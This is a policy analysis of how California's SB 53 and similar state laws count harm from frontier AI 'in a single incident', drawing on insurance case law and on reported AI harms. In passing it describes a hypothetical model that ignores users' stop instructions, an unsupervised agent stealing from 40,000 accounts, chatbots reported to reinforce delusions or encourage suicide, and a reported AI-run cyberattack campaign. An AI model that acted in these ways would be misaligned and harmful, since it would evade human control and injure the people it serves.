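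The coalition also argued that developers' safety protocols should concentrate on a few categories of risk, because a protocol covering too much would be less effective. Looking for signs of a biological attack is very different work from looking for patterns in millions of small frauds. That difference is a reason to give the two kinds of harm separate procedures, and perhaps separate thresholds, but it is a weaker reason to require no assessment of the second kind.

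### When the words went, and why

The bill that the committee considered at its 16 July hearing contained the longer phrase. The final text of 5 September kept only "a single incident". FastDemocracy, which tracks legislation, lists three rounds of amendments after the hearing, on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September.

The drafters more likely cut "scheme, or course of conduct" in the September rounds. According to the committee's analysis of the 5 September text, amendments since July had merged the separate definition of "dangerous capability" into the definition of catastrophic risk. This required the drafters to change the end of the same phrase from "involving a dangerous capability" to "involving a frontier model doing any of the following". The new ending did not make the cut grammatically necessary, since a scheme can involve a model doing something just as an incident can.

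The committee's July amendments had already halved the casualty figure from 100 people to 50. The analysis explains at some length why Wiener agreed to add a revenue threshold, audits and tiered penalties, but gives no reason for the lower casualty figure. The new figure appears only in the marked-up text, and the synopsis still describes the threshold as more than 100 deaths. A floor analysis of the 2 September version has the new figure, "more than 50 deaths", but doesn't mention incidents or schemes.

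The September analysis does not give a specific reason for removing "scheme, or course of conduct" either. It attributes the recent changes in general to a wish "to address opposition concerns" and lists about a dozen, including the loss of independent audits, a fivefold increase in the revenue threshold and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list includes "narrowing and refining various definitions" but does not identify the words about schemes.

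The Chamber of Commerce coalition's letter is probably the explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial. Several other phrases in the definition changed in the direction the letter had asked for:

- The coalition complained about the phrase "assist in a cyberattack", and the enacted text covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.
- It complained about "limited human intervention", and the standard became "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
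- It asked for exclusions for publicly available data and for contributions that were not material, and the enacted text contains versions of both.

The letter also proposed excluding blackmail and theft by deception, but the enacted list includes extortion and theft by false pretense. The letter may have had less influence on the two exclusions that were adopted than it appears, because the final text of SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, contained similar ones that he could have reused.

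Better evidence comes from September, when the coalition wrote again. It thanked Wiener for recent improvements and listed its remaining objections, which concerned the focus on large developers, companies that modify other companies' models, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties. In the excerpts the committee printed, the coalition no longer complained about how the bill counted harm, as one would expect if the September text had settled the matter.

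Other opponents' objections explain less about the change. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overreaching" because it covered hypothetical scenarios, but did not mention schemes or courses of conduct in its letter. It also objected to a "materially likely" standard and a $100 million compute-cost threshold. Neither was in the 8 July text, so the association seems to have been responding partly to a different version.

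Supporters don't appear to have pushed for the single-incident wording. A coalition led by the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, praised the July version for its "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents" but did not discuss how to add harms together. Anthropic's letter supporting the September version described catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". The company evidently assumed that the casualties would result from one incident, which is some further evidence that the single-incident condition does not apply only to property.

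The revised definition received little public scrutiny before the final votes. At the 11 September hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill had returned to her committee because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor. She allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each. The committee's analysis warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the new text had gone into print only late the previous week.

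The changes to the conduct list excluded some harms that meet the single-incident condition. The July text would have covered the power-grid attack in which a hacker supervises each step, because the model assists in a cyberattack. The enacted text probably does not cover it, even though the attack is plainly one incident. The July list also included any "serious or violent felony", which in California includes arson and voluntary manslaughter. The enacted list replaced that category with murder and assault.

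### New York's original definition

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still in committee. The act defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. The harm counted only if a large developer's frontier model caused or materially enabled it, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by committing certain crimes without meaningful human intervention.

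The bill had no single-incident condition and did not refer to related incidents, schemes or courses of conduct. On a plain reading, all the harm that the model caused or enabled in the listed ways counted toward the total. The bill also set no time limit, so harms from different years could presumably have been added together.

The original bill instead limited a developer's responsibility mainly through causation. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's action was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm by designing or securing the model differently. These requirements make as much sense for 1,000 small frauds as for one explosion, so a statute can protect a developer from blame for remote misuse without requiring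 all the harm to come from one event.

The list of crimes was also broader than California's, covering any crime under New York's penal law that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. An unsupervised model that recklessly caused a fatal train crash could have qualified, which is doubtful under California's list. New York also makes it a crime to intentionally cause or aid a suicide. A prosecutor could hardly have proved that a chatbot had intent, but a lawyer might have argued that separate suicides it recklessly encouraged should count toward the total.

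It isn't clear that New York's legislators meant to count harm across separate incidents. They may have had single disasters in mind and assumed that a requirement of 100 casualties made this obvious. But a court would have started from the text, which did not limit the harm to a single incident.

California Assembly committee staff overlooked this difference. In both July and September, they concluded that SB 53 and the RAISE Act "similarly define the types of risks and critical incidents". The dollar and casualty figures were almost identical in July. But by September, SB 53 required more than 50 casualties from a single incident and the RAISE Act required 100 from any number of incidents, so each definition covered some events that the other did not.

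*SB 53 FAQs*, an overview written that summer, made the related argument that SB 53 would add little work for a company that complied with bills in New York and Michigan. Both bills would also require large developers to publish safety policies, and Michigan's would add model reports and annual audits. The argument holds for the documents a company has to produce, but less so for the analysis in them, because a developer might have needed to add up harm across incidents for New York and consider each incident separately for California.

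Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Her office said the agreed version built on California's law and would create a common benchmark for the two states. The March 2026 amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the single-incident condition. Uniformity is a sensible reason for New York to have copied the definition, but it does not explain why California chose to count one incident at a time.

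The amendment also changed how the bill used the definition. The original bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Americans for Responsible Innovation cited this prohibition in November 2025 as one reason to prefer the bill to SB 53. The amended act dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. As in California, the legislature weakened developers' duties and narrowed how it counted harm at the same time.

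### Other states and Congress

With Illinois's law, three states now count harm in the same way. Each state that adopts the wording makes it harder to change. If one state alone added "scheme, or course of conduct", developers would have to assess risks that the other two leave out, and they could object that the state was breaking up a common standard.

Congress could replace the state definitions or leave them in place. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a federal programme for testing advanced AI systems. The bill defines an "adverse AI incident" by listing kinds of events and dangers, such as loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure, with no minimum number of deaths or dollars. The list also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy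 labour markets, even though those harms usually build up gradually.

Anthropic took a different approach in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring imminence would make it hard to block a model over cumulative harm, however catastrophe is defined, because damage that builds up over years is rarely imminent. The draft would also override some state laws. After safety advocates criticized it, Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

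A federal law could affect California's reporting system even without overriding it. SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as acceptable substitutes. According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, a substitute must be at least as strict as SB 53 and must be intended to assess and mitigate catastrophic risk. A federal rule that counted a whole scheme as one event would probably qualify if its other requirements were equivalent. A rule that covered more kinds of harm but required 100 deaths would be harder to judge, because its scope would be stricter than SB 53's but its death threshold would be more lenient.

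## What counts as one incident

SB 53 does not define "incident", so a worm that destroys data at 9,000 companies could count as one incident or 9,000. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, does define "critical safety incident", but it only lists events to report and gives no rule for counting them.

No court is known to have interpreted the phrase "a single incident" in SB 53, or in the New York and Illinois laws that repeat it. But judges have been deciding how many events occurred in insurance disputes for about a century, and the treaties on nuclear liability contain their own counting rule. These analogies would not bind a court reading SB 53, but a lawyer arguing about the phrase would probably start with them.

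Insurance policies often set a deductible (the part of a loss that the customer bears) and a limit (the most the insurer will pay) for each "occurrence". A deductible works rather like SB 53's severity threshold, because the losses from a single occurrence matter only if they exceed a set amount. Suppose a company has a $100,000 deductible and suffers 100 losses of $30,000 each. The insurer pays nothing if each loss is a separate occurrence, but $2.9 million if all 100 losses are one occurrence.

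### Counting injuries or causes

Courts that use the effect test count injuries, so 82 people harmed in separate conversations with a chatbot would be 82 occurrences, while courts that use the cause test count whatever produced the injuries. *Chapter Three*, part of a legal reference work, explains that courts using the cause test find one occurrence when one "proximate and uninterrupted" cause produces the damage. According to IRMI's *Variations on a Theme*, an article for insurance professionals, most American states follow the cause test, and the cases that discuss the effect test do so only to reject it. Results are still hard to predict, mainly because almost every injury has a chain of causes and the cause test doesn't specify how far back courts should look.

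In *Eott Energy Corp. v. Storebrand International Insurance*, California's leading case on property insurance, tanker drivers at a fuel depot had disabled the meters 653 times over 11 months and taken about $1.5 million of diesel, an average of roughly $2,300 each time. The owner's policy had a $100,000 deductible per occurrence, so the owner would recover nothing if each theft was a separate occurrence. California's Court of Appeal (Croskey, 1996) held that the thefts would be one occurrence if the owner could prove that a "systematic and organized scheme" had caused them, and sent the case back for a trial on that point.

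Croskey relied partly on decisions about defective products. One court had treated the repeated sale of faulty panelling, used in 1,400 vehicles, as one occurrence. Another had done the same for damage to 28 homes caused by a plaster manufacturer's failure to warn.

The insurer in the diesel case argued that "occurrence" meant "incident", and that nobody would call 653 thefts an incident. Croskey accepted that dictionaries and some courts defined the word that way. But the policy referred to "all claims" arising out of one occurrence, which suggested that an occurrence could include many claims. SB 53 uses the word "incident", which is a point against combining events. But under the statute, one incident can harm dozens of people.

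### How far back California courts look

Courts have since been more cautious than in the diesel case. In *B.H.D., Inc. v. Nippon Ins. Co* (Epstein, 1996), a thief posing as a customer stole from a jeweller on many visits over three months. The total exceeded the $10,000 deductible but no single theft did, and the jeweller recovered nothing. The policy applied the deductible to each loss "separately occurring", and there was no evidence that the thief had an overall plan.

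In *Apex Solutions, Inc. v. Falls Lake Insurance Management Company, Inc.* (2024), the California Court of Appeal considered a burglary at a cannabis business in Oakland. Intruders emptied one vault, and about 40 minutes later intruders broke into another. The business claimed more than $2.5 million in stock, but its policy paid up to $600,000 per occurrence, so the court had to decide whether the business was owed $600,000 or $1.2 million. It found one occurrence because the evidence pointed to a single coordinated raid. The court thought it mattered whether the burglars were working together, not whether the same people had opened both vaults.

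The insurer had wanted to go further and treat that week's civil unrest in Oakland as the cause. The court refused because it wanted to avoid a "limitless bundling of injuries". It held that the cause must be "so closely linked in time and space" that an average person would see a single event. The 653 diesel thefts would be hard to describe that way, yet the court treated the diesel case as the leading authority. A California lawyer could therefore cite the same line of cases to combine a year of thefts or to count them separately.

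Harm that continues for years can still count as one occurrence. In *Safeco Ins. Co. v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (2007), a homeowner was liable for about $4 million after a landslide buried a neighbour's yard. The homeowner's main policies had a limit of $500,000 per occurrence. The California Court of Appeal found one occurrence because one uninterrupted cause had produced all the damage. The law firm Troutman explains that the court considered it irrelevant that the injuries had continued into later policy periods.

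*London Market Insurers v. Superior Court* (Suzukawa 2007), an asbestos case, is the hardest California precedent for anyone who wants to count a flawed AI model as one incident. Kaiser Cement made asbestos products for more than 30 years, and by 2004 more than 24,000 people had sued it. Its main insurer, which had paid over $50 million, argued that all the claims in a given year came from one occurrence, the manufacture and sale of the products. That would have limited its total liability to $8.3 million. Suzukawa rejected the argument because an "event" is a discrete happening at a specific time. He wrote that a series of related explosions could qualify, but that three decades of manufacturing was "an ongoing course of conduct". He held that the relevant occurrence was exposure to asbestos.

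Suzukawa didn't conclude that there were 24,000 occurrences. One of the policies' aggregation rules combined all damages from "one lot of goods", meaning a single batch. A version of an AI model is somewhat like a batch, since every user receives the same product with the same flaw. But the batch rule applied because it was in the insurance contract, and SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

New York's courts may count incidents differently from California's, even though the two states' statutes have the same wording. Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Rules That Series of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015) describes a case in which a box attached to a truck struck an overpass and fell onto the road, where two other vehicles hit it within minutes. The court counted three accidents, even though the first had led to the other two. In liability cases, New York judges generally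 look to the event that made the insured person liable, "not some point further back in the causal chain", according to an earlier opinion, *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (OpenJurist).

### One attack or two at the World Trade Center

That quotation comes from the best-known dispute over counting events. In July 2001 Silverstein Properties, which had just leased the World Trade Center, arranged about $3.5 billion of property insurance "per occurrence" from roughly two dozen insurers. On 11 September, hijackers flew two aircraft into the towers 16 minutes apart. The loss far exceeded $3.5 billion, so Silverstein could recover up to that amount if the attack was one occurrence and up to $7 billion if it was two.

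Almost none of the insurers had issued a final policy, so the courts had to work out which terms each had accepted. Silverstein's broker had circulated a form that defined an occurrence as all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes", regardless of the time or area involved. In 2003 the federal appeals court for New York held that the attack was one occurrence under that definition. Where a contract left "occurrence" undefined, the court found the word ambiguous and left its meaning to a jury.

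Juries then reached different answers for different insurers. They found that the broker's definition bound most of the insurers in the trial, who therefore owed one payment, and that nine others had agreed to terms under which the attack counted as two occurrences. Walker (2006) upheld these verdicts in *SR International Business Insurance v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC*. According to Business Insurance (2007), insurers providing $2.41 billion of the cover had to count the attack once, and those providing $1.13 billion had to count it twice. The maximum payout was therefore about $4.68 billion, and Silverstein eventually recovered about $4.6 billion.

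The facts were the same for every insurer and only the contracts differed, so the dispute offers little help with what "incident" means in general. It does show how useful a short definition can be, because the broker's sentence settled the matter without a jury, while a trial was needed where the word was undefined.

### Events, origins and 72 hours

English insurance law has two standard phrases for combining losses, one "event" and one "originating cause". The House of Lords held in *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996) that they are not equivalent. The case followed negligent underwriting at Lloyd's of London that had caused heavy losses to its investors. Policies covering the underwriters' agents combined claims from one originating cause, but the reinsurance behind those policies combined losses from one event. "Incident" is much closer to "event", which happens at a particular time and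 place, than to "originating cause", which can be a continuing state of affairs, such as an underwriter's mistaken approach to risk.

Insurers buy catastrophe reinsurance to cover their own losses from disasters. To avoid disputes over what counts as one event, these contracts often include an hours clause, which is arbitrary but easy to apply. It combines the losses from a peril such as a windstorm or earthquake within a fixed period, commonly 72 hours, and the insurer can usually choose when the period starts.

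An hours clause can also be a reason to count losses it doesn't mention separately. In 1995 an arsonist who had lost several cases set fire to four courthouses in Contra Costa County, California, one in August and three within about an hour in September. The fires caused $14 million in damage, and the county's main policies paid up to $5 million per occurrence. Another insurer, Lexington, would owe $7.5 million if the fires were one occurrence. According to the California Court of Appeal, a federal appeals court found four occurrences, partly because the policy had a 72-hour rule for earthquakes and floods, which would have been unnecessary if related losses could always be combined.

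Nuclear liability law is a closer analogy in one respect, because it defines "incident". The Vienna Convention on nuclear liability defines a nuclear incident as "any occurrence or series of occurrences having the same origin" that causes nuclear damage. The amended Paris Convention, which covers mainly western European countries, uses the same phrase. If a damaged reactor releases radiation, stops and then releases more because of the same fault, the two releases are one incident.

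The amended Paris Convention requires operators to be liable for at least €700 million per incident. Where a country caps liability at that figure, an operator responsible for two releases owes up to €700 million if they count as one incident and up to €1.4 billion if they count as two. The treaties also support an argument against reading SB 53 broadly, because their drafters defined "incident" to include a series, while California's drafters used the word without that addition.

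### Three AI cases

In each of the following three hypothetical cases, the total harm exceeds a threshold in SB 53 and the model's conduct is at least arguably on the statute's list. The main question is how many incidents there were.

In the first example, a developer releases a faulty update to a model that operates medical equipment in people's homes. The model starts to ignore some users' instructions to stop, which might count as evading the user's control. Over three weeks, 70 people suffer serious injuries in separate homes, 38 of them in the worst 72 hours.

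The cause test points towards one incident, because one defect produced every injury, as with the panelling and the plaster. The asbestos case is weaker authority here than it first appears, because an update released on a particular day is much more like an event than 30 years of manufacturing is. Ordinary speech also supports counting one incident. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, people generally called it one outage. But those computers failed within hours, while these injuries happen weeks apart, each in a different place.

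Someone tells an autonomous agent to make as much money as it can. Over 150 days, with no meaningful human oversight, it steals $1.1 billion from 40,000 accounts, an average of $27,500 each. This is very like the diesel case, and the argument for counting the thefts as one incident is stronger if there is evidence in the agent's logs that it planned them as a campaign. If it took opportunities as they arose, it would be more like the jewellery thief. An hours clause would exclude the case either way, because at a steady pace the agent steals only about $22 million in any 72 hours.

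The answer could change if the agent emptied all 40,000 accounts in ten minutes, because an average person might well see that as a single event. California's requirement that losses be close "in space" is harder to apply, since the accounts belong to people in many countries but the software may run in one data centre.

Suppose a company releases a model that anyone can download. Over two years, 40 criminals who have never met use its expert-level advice to make toxic gas, and each seriously injures two people, for a total of 80. The cause test probably gives 40 incidents, because each criminal decided to attack independently. There is some authority for looking further back, since Croskey cited a case in which 11 lawsuits over police violence counted as one occurrence because they all alleged a single policy of condoning brutality. By analogy, the common cause would be the developer's decision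 to release the model without adequate safeguards. The analogy is weak, because the police officers worked for the institution whose policy was at issue, while the criminals don't work for the developer.

| Way of counting | Faulty update | Thieving agent | Unconnected criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each injury or loss (effect test) | 70 | 40,000 | 80 |
| Common cause (cause test) | Probably one | One, if it had a common plan | Probably 40 |
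| Event closely linked in time and space | Doubtful | Probably many | 40 |
| Originating cause (English law) | One | Probably one | Arguably one |
| Same origin (nuclear treaties) | Probably one | Probably one | Arguably one |

### Objections to borrowing from insurance

In an insurance dispute over who pays, each side's preferred way of counting depends on the size of the loss. Croskey remarked that the diesel owner's insurer would have argued for a single loss if the thefts had exceeded the policy's limit instead of falling below the deductible. Walker made a similar point about the World Trade Center. The broker had drafted a broad definition to help the customer, who would usually want to pay only one deductible, but the definition saved the insurers money.

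Courts resolve such insurance disputes by asking what the parties to the contract expected, but they would interpret SB 53 by asking what the Legislature intended. The expectations of a fuel company or a jeweller have little bearing on that. The court in the World Trade Center case was reluctant to apply rules from liability insurance even to property insurance, and applying them to a disclosure statute would be a larger step. But this objection doesn't necessarily favour a narrow reading, because courts must construe SB 53 liberally. If a developer counts several events as one, the only consequence is that it has more to assess and disclose.

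The deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" from the bill is a more serious obstacle. Croskey combined the diesel thefts because they might have been a scheme, and Suzukawa contrasted an event with a course of conduct. A court might conclude that the Legislature considered and rejected both ideas, which would be particularly damaging in the case of the thieving agent. The reply is that the deletion shows only that a scheme alone is not enough to make several acts one incident. Several acts can still be one incident, as when two aircraft strike two towers.

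The argument for counting the faulty update as one incident doesn't depend on the deleted words, because releasing it was a single act. But the statute refers to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, which suggests that the incident is what the model does in each home, not what the developer did beforehand. The same wording makes it very difficult to treat releasing a model to unconnected criminals as the incident.

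Under a cause-based reading, the faulty update and the agent's thefts could each count as a single incident, but a court could reasonably reject that reading in either case. Until a court rules, developers will decide for themselves how to count. A developer that treated 40,000 thefts as 40,000 incidents, and so reported no catastrophic risk from them, could credibly argue that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

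## Documented AI harms tested against the definition

Developers apply California's definition of catastrophic risk to possible future harms. Since 2025, companies and public agencies have also published figures on actual harms, including suicides and delusions linked to chatbots, AI-assisted fraud, deceptive election content and cyberattacks. These figures are a better guide to how common each problem is than to how much of it AI caused.

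### Suicides and delusions

No government agency appears to publish a count of deaths linked to chatbots, so the known cases come mainly from lawsuits and the press. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. The same month, a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT apparently agreed with his delusions about her. By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

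The best figures on users in crisis come from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts weekly users at more than 800 million, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, with some overlap.

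To produce these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of warning signs, had clinicians review them, and looked for matching conversations. The company warns that small changes in method can change the results a lot because the conversations are so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 healthy users would add about 400,000 people to the weekly count. OpenAI acknowledges false positives but doesn't give their rate.

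These numbers do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal or psychotic. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair, and some may feel better afterward. OpenAI also tested its model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 91% of the replies met its standards. The test did not measure deaths or injuries. Applying its 9% failure rate to the 1.2 million would probably overstate the number of bad replies, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to provoke them.

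### Fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) first tracked AI-related complaints in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly $40,000 per complaint. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the losses, and scams in which criminals imitated a relative in distress accounted for just over $5 million.

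The figures depend on victims noticing AI and reporting it. The FBI argues that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, since investment scams as a whole took more than $8 billion. That is plausible, but the gap between $632 million and $8 billion doesn't prove it, because plenty of scams work without AI. The figures may also include some fraud committed without AI, such as a scam selling a fake "AI trading" product.

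The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the true cost of AI-enabled crime at $6.3 billion. It multiplies the FBI's figure by 7.1 because a 2017 survey found that about 14% of financial fraud victims reported the crime to law enforcement. The survey is old, and the share of victims who report isn't the same as the share of losses reported. Someone who loses $145,000, the average in AI-related investment complaints, is probably more likely to contact the FBI than someone who loses $200, which would make the multiplier too high. But the federation notes that some studies have found reporting rates of only 4–5%, which would imply losses of roughly $18 billion to $22 billion.

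Neither estimate measures how much less victims would have lost if the criminals had not had AI. The FBI also doesn't identify the models involved, which matters under SB 53 because criminals can clone a voice or fake a video with small specialised programs that are not frontier models.

### Election content and influence operations

Researchers studying AI in elections have counted spending and videos, since there are no casualties and almost no property losses to count. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 American midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026). The total includes ads that used AI only in place of stock footage, so it is a poor measure of deception. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project,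 which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026). One video showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that the candidate never gave.

None of these counts shows whether an ad changed anyone's vote. AI companies' reports on the covert campaigns they have caught have the same limitation. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, a total that includes scammers and hackers as well as propagandists. Such reports omit whatever the company missed, and a network's removal is weak evidence of how many people it persuaded.

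In *Generative AI and Democracy*, a study for the Council of Europe, Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026) describe people using synthetic content to intimidate and manipulate voters. They also warn that AI assistants could undermine journalism's finances by competing with news sites for readers. The study doesn't try to total these effects, and it isn't obvious what unit to measure them in.

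### Cyberattacks on many victims

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026) linked many of the breaches to AI. A single break-in at a software supplier can lead many of its clients to file reports, so the number of reports can exceed the number of attacks. The reports also don't measure losses, and a company that discovers a break-in often can't tell whether the intruder used an AI model.

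The problem looks much smaller in American complaint data for 2025. The FBI's figures include a total of 144 AI-related complaints about data breaches, malware, ransomware, botnets and phone-number hijacking, with losses of just over $6 million. These figures are surely too low. The FBI's ransomware losses, for example, normally leave out lost business, wages and repair costs, and some companies report no loss at all.

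Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Those interventions could count as meaningful human oversight, which would exclude such an attack from SB 53's definition, however much damage it did.

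### Applying the tests

| Test | Suicides and delusions | Fraud | Election content | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | Unknown | $893 million reported to the FBI in 2025; possibly several times more | None of a kind that counts | Unknown |
| Harm per event | Usually one or two people | About $40,000 per complaint | None of a kind that counts | Usually one organisation per report |
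| Listed conduct | No | Only if the model acts unsupervised | No | Only if the model acts unsupervised |
| Clear of the exclusions | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Would adding events together be enough? | No | Only for unsupervised fraud | No | Only for unsupervised attacks |

The entry is "mostly" because of the exclusion for public information. If a chatbot described a suicide method that any search engine would find, the developer could argue that the exclusion applied. That argument would be harder to make if the chatbot had spent months encouraging the user's suicide.

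Fraud and cyberattacks by unsupervised models cause the kind of harm the definition covers, but the harm is spread over too many events. At the average loss in the FBI's data, about 25,000 complaints would have to count as one incident to exceed $1 billion, which is more than all the AI-related complaints of 2025. A single theft can exceed that threshold, however. In February 2025 the FBI attributed a $1.5 billion theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, to North Korea. If thieves directed a frontier model through each step of such a theft, the conduct test would exclude it even though the loss came from one incident. Since human criminals direct most AI-assisted fraud in the FBI's account, the conduct test probably excludes more of it than the single-incident condition does.

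Damage to elections falls outside the definition because of the type of harm involved. If a forged video released the night before a national vote changed the result, it would be a single event with a single cause, but it would not qualify because nobody died and no property was lost. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies the gradual loss of a shared sense of what is true as a systemic risk, one that can emerge without any single AI system behaving badly. Counting several events together would not capture that harm, since there may be no distinct event to count.

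Deaths linked to chatbots fail both the single-incident and conduct tests, as does the hypothetical case of the deluded users. The conduct test could exclude even a mass shooting planned with a chatbot's help. The states that have sued OpenAI allege that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed about 60 people and wounded hundreds in one evening. If a chatbot had helped him choose his position and rifles, the toll would have exceeded the threshold in a single incident. The risk would still not have counted as catastrophic under the statute, because guns are not among the listed weapons and a human committed the murders.

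### Do other laws fill the gap?

Defenders of the narrow definition can reply that other rules already deal with these harms. Fraud is a crime whatever tools the criminal uses, consumer law bars companies from misleading customers about safety, and developers ban many harmful uses in their terms of use. California's legislators clearly didn't intend SB 53 to be their only response to AI. Two weeks after signing it, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots.

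The consumer-protection suits support this view. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and several states sent the company a subpoena about user safety that same month, as *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports. On 14 October Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued separately in their own courts, accusing OpenAI of violating state consumer-protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted policies that applied to the whole industry.

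A state doesn't need 51 victims or a single incident to bring a consumer law case like this, and the sums can be far larger than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the same approach had won $942 million from Meta, and that the suits against OpenAI came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Attorneys general evidently think consumer law covers false claims about chatbot safety that SB 53 probably wouldn't punish.

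States have also been slow to sue. The Raines' son died in April 2025, and the first state sued 14 months later. Only nine states had sued by mid-October 2026, and California was not one of them. Consumer law works best when there are identifiable victims or statements that a court can call misleading. If the victims were as scattered as those in the earlier medical-advice example, their families might never suspect the chatbot, and prosecutors would have little to investigate.

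California's companion-chatbot law requires more of operators before harm occurs. Operators may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless they have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to crisis services, and operators must publish it. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

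This law fills part of the gap for suicide. It does much less for delusions or medical advice, and a developer could dispute that a general assistant is a "companion". The annual count will show how often chatbots refer people to help, but not how many people they harm. The law also doesn't require a developer to estimate before release whether a new model will be worse for vulnerable users than the last one.

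Fraud law is much older and can treat thousands of thefts as one scheme, but it mainly targets fraudsters, many of whom are abroad, and recovering money from them is difficult. In 2025 the FBI and banks tried to freeze $1.16 billion in stolen payments and froze $679 million, or 58%. That rate is impressive, but it covers only 3,900 cases in a year when the FBI received about a million complaints of internet crime, with total reported losses of $20.9 billion.

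The Consumer Federation of America, Santa Clara County and the attorney general of the Virgin Islands have each sued Meta, seeking to hold it responsible for scam advertisements it carries. If those suits succeed, lawyers may try a similar theory against the developer of a model used to write scams. For now, ordinary fraud law doesn't require a developer to find out how much its next model would help a swindler.

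Developers' usage policies cover the widest range of harms, including deceptive election content. OpenAI has moved persuasion out of its safety framework and now handles it partly through its usage policies. Such policies matter more than usual for political advertising because American free-speech law limits what legislators can ban. But a company writes its own policy, can change it, and usually enforces it by closing accounts after noticing misuse. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of failures in a safeguard meant to work sooner.

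The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives usage policies a small legal role. It requires every frontier developer to publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, whether or not they concern catastrophic risk. The developer does not have to disclose how often people break the restrictions or how well it enforces them.

The main reply to the defence is that these rules, apart from the chatbot protocols, mostly apply after someone has been harmed. SB 53, by contrast, requires risk assessments by the time a model is released. None of the consumer, chatbot or fraud laws described here requires a similar assessment of whether a model will worsen delusions, help with fraud or deceive voters.

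This reply is right about what the laws require but understates what they can encourage. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for it before release, and one that skipped an obvious test may look negligent in court. But a worrying test result can also become evidence for the plaintiffs, which gives companies a reason not to test, and a duty to assess would take away that option.

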